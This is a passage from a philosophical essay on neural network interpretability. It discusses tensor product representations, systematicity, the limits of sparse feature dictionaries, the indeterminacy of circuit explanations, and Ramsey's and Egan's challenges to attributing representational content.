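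Splitting concepts into finer features doesn't supply the missing structure. Having a handle may be part of the definition of a cup, but it isn't part of the symbol for a cup in the way that "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary". If we represent each clause by three features, such as John as agent, loving, and Mary as the person affected, then "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" gets the same six features as "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally". A separate feature for every combination of agent, verb and person affected would distinguish them, but 1,000 people and 100 verbs would require 100 million features.

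Fodor and Pylyshyn believed that human thought is systematic, so that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A system that forms both thoughts by rearranging the same parts has this ability automatically, but a network with one node per thought could have a node for one and not the other. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists. If their networks can't explain systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of thought, and if they explain it by implementing a symbolic system, they aren't an alternative to symbolic systems.

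### Binding words to roles

Smolensky's answer, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), was the tensor product representation, which builds structured expressions out of vectors. Each item, or filler, has a vector *f*, and each role it can play has a vector *r*. The tensor product *f* ⊗ *r* is a table of every entry of *f* multiplied by every entry of *r*. The sum of these tables, Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ, represents the whole expression. The Othello-GPT probe that combined squares with labels has the same form.

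For example, let "dog" be (1, 2) and "cat" be (3, 1), and let the chaser role be (1, 0) and the chased role be (0, 1).

| Sentence | Sum of the two animals' vectors | Sum of the tensor products |
|---|---|---|
| The dog chases the cat | (4, 3) | rows (1, 3) and (2, 1) |
| The cat chases the dog | (4, 3) | rows (3, 1) and (1, 2) |

Adding the animals' vectors gives the same result for both sentences, but their tensor products differ. To find out who is chasing, we multiply each row by the chaser vector. For the first sentence, this gives (1, 2), the vector for "dog".

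With these roles, the dog's vector is the first column of the table. A network could equally use the roles (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The table for the first sentence then has the rows (−1.8, 2.6) and (0.4, 2.2), and no entry depends on the dog's vector alone. Taking the dot product of each row with (0.6, 0.8) still gives exactly the dog's vector, (1, 2).

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts of a genuine symbolic expression must be present whenever the whole is, so that they can affect what happens next. On their view, a vector that we can recover only by calculation is not such a part. This requirement is partly a matter of definition, but whether the dog's vector has effects is an empirical question. A later layer can perform the same multiplication. A researcher can test for effects by replacing the dog's contribution to the sum and checking whether the output changes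 to match.

### What trained networks approximate

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (August 2026), McCoy, Soulos, Smolensky and a colleague tested whether networks develop such representations without being designed to.

In the simplest experiment, a network learned to reverse lists of up to six letters. Its encoder turned a list into one vector, and its decoder turned that vector into the reversed list. McCoy and colleagues fitted an equation, *W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*, to the encoder's vectors. The fillers *f*ᵢ represented the letters, the roles *r*ᵢ represented their positions, and *W* and *b* allowed for stretching, rotating and shifting the result. They then gave the decoder the equation's vectors in place of the encoder's. Their main measure, approximation accuracy, is the share of new lists for which the decoder's output was still entirely correct.

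"Approximate" therefore means that the equation's vectors work as well as the originals for this decoder, even if the two sets aren't identical. In ten separately trained networks, approximation accuracy was at least 99.98% when each role combined a letter's positions counted from both ends of the list. It was poor when the roles were positions from the left alone, or when every letter had the same role. Across twelve combinations of task and network design, the roles based on both ends had an average accuracy of at least 97.3%.

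This success isn't guaranteed. If the roles are positions from the left, the vectors must satisfy equations such as QMZ − QS + VS = VMZ, where each string stands for its vector, and most functions a network could compute don't satisfy them. The number of adjustable parameters doesn't explain the results either, since one set of 729 roles, based on each letter's neighbours, did worse than the 21 roles based on each letter's position from both ends.

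McCoy and colleagues also found good approximations in seven large language models. In one intervention, they changed the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" applied to the lawyer, and the model then behaved as if it had been given the altered sentence. An equation fitted only to sentences where "scientist" was not the subject also worked on sentences where it was. This counts against strong context dependence, since the vector for "scientist" still worked in a role the word never had in the fitting data.

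The results support claims about structure more than claims about content. A good approximation includes everything the decoder needs, but it may also include distinctions the network doesn't make. For example, roles based on both ends would perfectly fit a network that used only positions from the left, because those roles include the positions from the left. So the fit doesn't determine which roles the network represents. McCoy and colleagues chose the fillers and roles themselves, for tasks that people already describe with symbols. They claim only that the network's vectors have the structure of tensor products, not that the network calculates them. A filler for the word "dog" could also be about dogs, furry animals or the word itself.

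Such structure also doesn't guarantee systematic behaviour. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, 2025) retested a network that Lake and Baroni trained in 2023 to infer the rules of invented languages from a few examples. In the worst test case, it answered only 41% of the questions correctly, partly because it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice". Woydt and colleagues conclude that neural networks still lack human-like systematicity, but their new experiments covered only one small network, so they provide little evidence about current language models.

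### Features may not be the units of the computation

The strong feature hypothesis is the claim that a network's whole computation consists of operations on features that people can each interpret in isolation. If it were true, a large enough dictionary of features would completely describe the network. The weaker claim that many directions represent understandable properties has much better support, but the strong hypothesis doesn't follow from it.

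A dictionary can list combinations without showing how the network forms them. Suppose a network represents 100 animals as chasing or being chased, using 100 filler vectors and two role vectors. A sparse autoencoder could learn 200 features, one for each animal in each role, and reconstruct every activation perfectly. The feature labels would all be correct, but they wouldn't show that "dog as chaser" and "dog as chased" share the filler vector for dog. As with feature splitting, a larger dictionary doesn't help find the units that the network combines.

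Another problem is that some states may make sense only as steps in a procedure. A program that repeats an operation five times needs a variable to count the repetitions, but that variable need not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network contained such a counter, somebody looking at the texts that activate it most strongly would probably find nothing in common among them. Only somebody who already understood the procedure could easily describe the counter's content as "three repetitions done".

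Knowledge can also affect behaviour without any state that represents it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. For example, a chess program's circuits may produce only legal knight moves without looking up a statement of the rule. The chess system AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it ranks one move above another because of thousands of positions examined in the search, there may be no state that represents the reason.

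These examples show that this can happen, but not how often it does. Othello-GPT may be a mixed case. It explicitly represents the disc on each square, and Singh and colleagues found neurons for particular disc patterns that make a move legal. Many such neurons together could produce legal moves without any state that represents the general rule about trapping discs.

Tacit knowledge is a reason to doubt that every content belongs to a separate internal state. The network as a whole may still have the content, since we can still say that AlphaZero knows how knights move. But a researcher who searched only for features could miss a capacity, or even a goal, that is spread across the computation.

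### Several explanations of one network

More than one account of a network's computation may pass every test, even when the network is small enough to examine completely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks that compute simple logical functions such as XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

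Two accounts can fit the same activations. For example, suppose a simplified network has two internal neurons and answers "yes" when the first neuron's activation exceeds the second's by more than 0.5.

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Only *B* on | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | yes |
| Only *A* on | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | yes |
| Both on | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

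If we count neuron 1 as active at 0.8 or above and neuron 2 as active only at 1, the neurons represent "at least one input is on" and "both inputs are on". The network then answers "yes" when at least one input is on but not both. If we instead count neuron 1 as active at 0.9 or above and neuron 2 at 0.2 or above, they represent "*A* is on" and "*B* is on", and the network answers "yes" when the two differ. Both accounts give the right answer for all four combinations of inputs.

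Here we can use an intervention to decide between the two accounts. When only *B* is on, we can patch in neuron 1's value from the run with both inputs on, which raises it from 0.8 to 1. If the neurons mean "*A* is on" and "*B* is on", the answer should change to "no". But the difference is now 0.8, so the answer stays "yes", as the other account predicts.

Méloux and colleagues found that in real networks, interventions may not be enough to single out one interpretation. They applied two common research strategies to a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that had learned XOR. In the first, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and then assigned a logical operation to each neuron. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

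With the other strategy, they started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network that could implement it. They tested only two algorithms, one that combines "at least one is on" with "not both are on" and one that combines "*A* without *B*" with "*B* without *A*". They counted a match as perfect if changing the matched neurons always changed the output in the way the algorithm implies. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

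When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm strategy. None of the networks in this comparison had exactly one circuit interpretation.

The counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement about content, because the same algorithm placed in different neurons counts as two explanations, and a network may contain spare copies. A circuit that can compute XOR on its own may also contribute little in the intact network. But the two algorithms require different intermediate variables, and both passed the intervention test, so the explanations disagree about content as well as location. A functional theory of content doesn't obviously help, since both algorithms explain the network's success at XOR.

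The result therefore supports the view that content is indeterminate, at least for intermediate states in tiny networks. It doesn't suggest that these states lack content or that people lack the concepts to describe them, since "both inputs are on" is a very simple content. The problem may also be less severe in networks that do more. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of one size on several logical functions at once, the number of interpretations fell as the number of functions rose from one to four. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers alone.

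They consider preferring the simplest explanation but doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. A stricter approach would require an explanation to account for all the network's states, including those a circuit leaves out. Nobody has yet shown that this would leave only one explanation of a large language model.

### Causes that may not stand for anything

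All of these explanations assume that the states stand for something. Ramsey challenged this kind of assumption in his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*. He argued that anyone who calls a state a representation must explain how it does the job of representing. He called this requirement the job description challenge. Without such an explanation, he argued, "representation" is just another word for an intermediate cause.

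The firing pin of a gun, one of Ramsey's examples, moves reliably when somebody pulls the trigger and makes the gun fire, as its designers intended. Yet we gain nothing by saying that it represents the pulling of the trigger. Ramsey thought that many supposed representations in neuroscience and connectionism are similar, in that they respond to a condition and pass the effect along.

The challenge applies to the dog direction. Dogs produce a high value along it, the high value makes the network answer "dog", and training favoured this arrangement. But we could describe the firing pin in the same terms. The possibility of error doesn't obviously distinguish them either, since a worn firing pin may slip when nobody has pulled the trigger, though we would call this a malfunction rather than a false report.

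Ramsey accepted that a state can meet the challenge if it is part of an internal model that the system uses in place of the thing modelled, as a traveller uses a map. Othello-GPT's encoding of the board is a better candidate by this standard than a single "dog" direction, because changing one disc's owner in the activations made the predicted moves fit the whole altered board. The effect of one square's state depended on the states for other squares, just as the use of a mark on a map depends on the other marks.

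The standard may be too strict, because a simple detector can be useful to several later processes. If the same direction helps a network name an animal, estimate its weight and decide whether it could guard a house, then "there is a dog" explains what these uses have in common. But this reply needs a further condition, such as flexible use, that the firing pin does not meet. If ablating a state changes the output, that is evidence that the state is a cause, but it doesn't settle whether the state is a representation. Ramsey's argument is the most direct threat in this section to content of any kind, though it applies only to states that work like relays.

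### Is content only a gloss?

Egan accepts that scientists find talk of content useful but denies that it explains anything. According to Heemskerk's *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025), Egan distinguishes the theory proper from a gloss that helps people understand it. The theory proper specifies the mathematical function a system computes, how it computes it, and which things in the environment reliably accompany its internal states. Egan thinks this is enough to explain the system's successes and occasional failures.

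Suppose a brain area responds to faces, to face-like shapes, and perhaps to two dots above a curved line. A scientist who says it represents faces has chosen the description that best connects the research with what readers care about. Similarly, on Egan's view, we would completely describe the dog direction by saying that the network computes *v* · *h*, that the result is high for dogs in ordinary pictures, and that later layers turn a high result into the answer "dog". Adding that the direction represents dogs would make the description easier to follow but would not help us predict anything new.

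Egan sets two conditions for content to be part of the theory proper. First, scientists would have to use content to distinguish kinds of state, so that a change in content made a difference to the system itself. Second, a natural relation between the state and the world would have to determine the content, independently of what scientists find convenient.

Heemskerk accepts both conditions and argues that some research on face recognition meets them. In 2017, Chang and Tsao described each of a large set of faces by 50 numbers, 25 for shape and 25 for appearance, such as skin texture and colour. They found that face cells in macaques compute the dot product of these numbers with weights specific to each cell. Some cells responded mainly to shape and others to appearance.

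Suppose a face is described by four numbers, (3, 1, 2, 4), where the first two describe its shape and the last two its appearance. A shape cell with preferences (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) gives 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. An appearance cell with preferences (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) gives 1.2 + 3.2 = 4.4. Heemskerk argues that both cells compute the same function, a dot product, so only what they encode can explain why Chang and Tsao treat them as different kinds.

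Egan has a good answer, which is that the two cells use different lists of preferences, and multiplying by different lists gives different functions, just as doubling a number is a different function from tripling it. Heemskerk anticipates this answer and replies that nothing in the mathematics explains why a cell has those preferences or what they contribute to recognising faces, and that to explain this we have to know that the first numbers describe shape. But Egan's theory proper already includes facts about what accompanies a cell's activity, so she can explain the difference without calling it content.

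The disagreement is therefore partly about whether to call a correlation that a system uses "content". Heemskerk more usefully suggests limiting a state's content to what the rest of the system can decode from it. If a cell carries information that later areas can't extract, a change in that information makes no difference to the system. This limit resembles Harding's criterion of use, and it gives scientists a reason, independent of their readers, to prefer one content over another. Chang and Tsao showed that they could reconstruct faces from about 200 cells, but they only hypothesised that the brain does something similar, so their evidence doesn't establish content in this sense.

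Heemskerk also thinks it is a mistake to demand perfectly determinate content. Several mathematical functions can model the same neuron, yet Egan doesn't conclude that functions are only a gloss. Content only needs to be as determinate as other things scientists test. For example, Chang and Tsao's most important dimension of shape combines the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. No ordinary word means this, but the definition is exact enough for another laboratory to measure it. We can therefore specify and test a state's content even if no everyday concept matches it.

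### Choosing a decomposition for a purpose

If a network allows several good descriptions, researchers may not need to look for a single correct one. Williams and colleagues criticise the assumption that every network has "One True Decomposition" that the right method would find. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without treating only one of these levels as real. Similarly, one division of a network into parts may be best for controlling its outputs, another for understanding how it generalises, and another for detecting deception.

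This pluralist answer works well against some of the arguments above. Smolensky's circuit network obeys Ohm's law at one level and satisfies many weak numerical constraints at another, and we can use whichever description suits the question. Word-like labels fail for single units, but they may still be right for larger patterns.

Pluralism is less successful with Méloux and colleagues' results, because they deliberately kept the purpose and the kind of simplification the same and still found incompatible explanations. A pluralist could reply that any explanation that predicts the output and lets us control it is good enough. That may be true for someone who only wants to steer the network on familiar inputs. But two explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree about untested inputs or interventions, and then at most one of them will be right.

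There are also limits to how far a researcher's purposes can determine what a network represents. A researcher may reasonably choose to describe a language model by its directions, its circuits or its behaviour as a whole, but needing a lie detector doesn't make a direction track whether statements are true.
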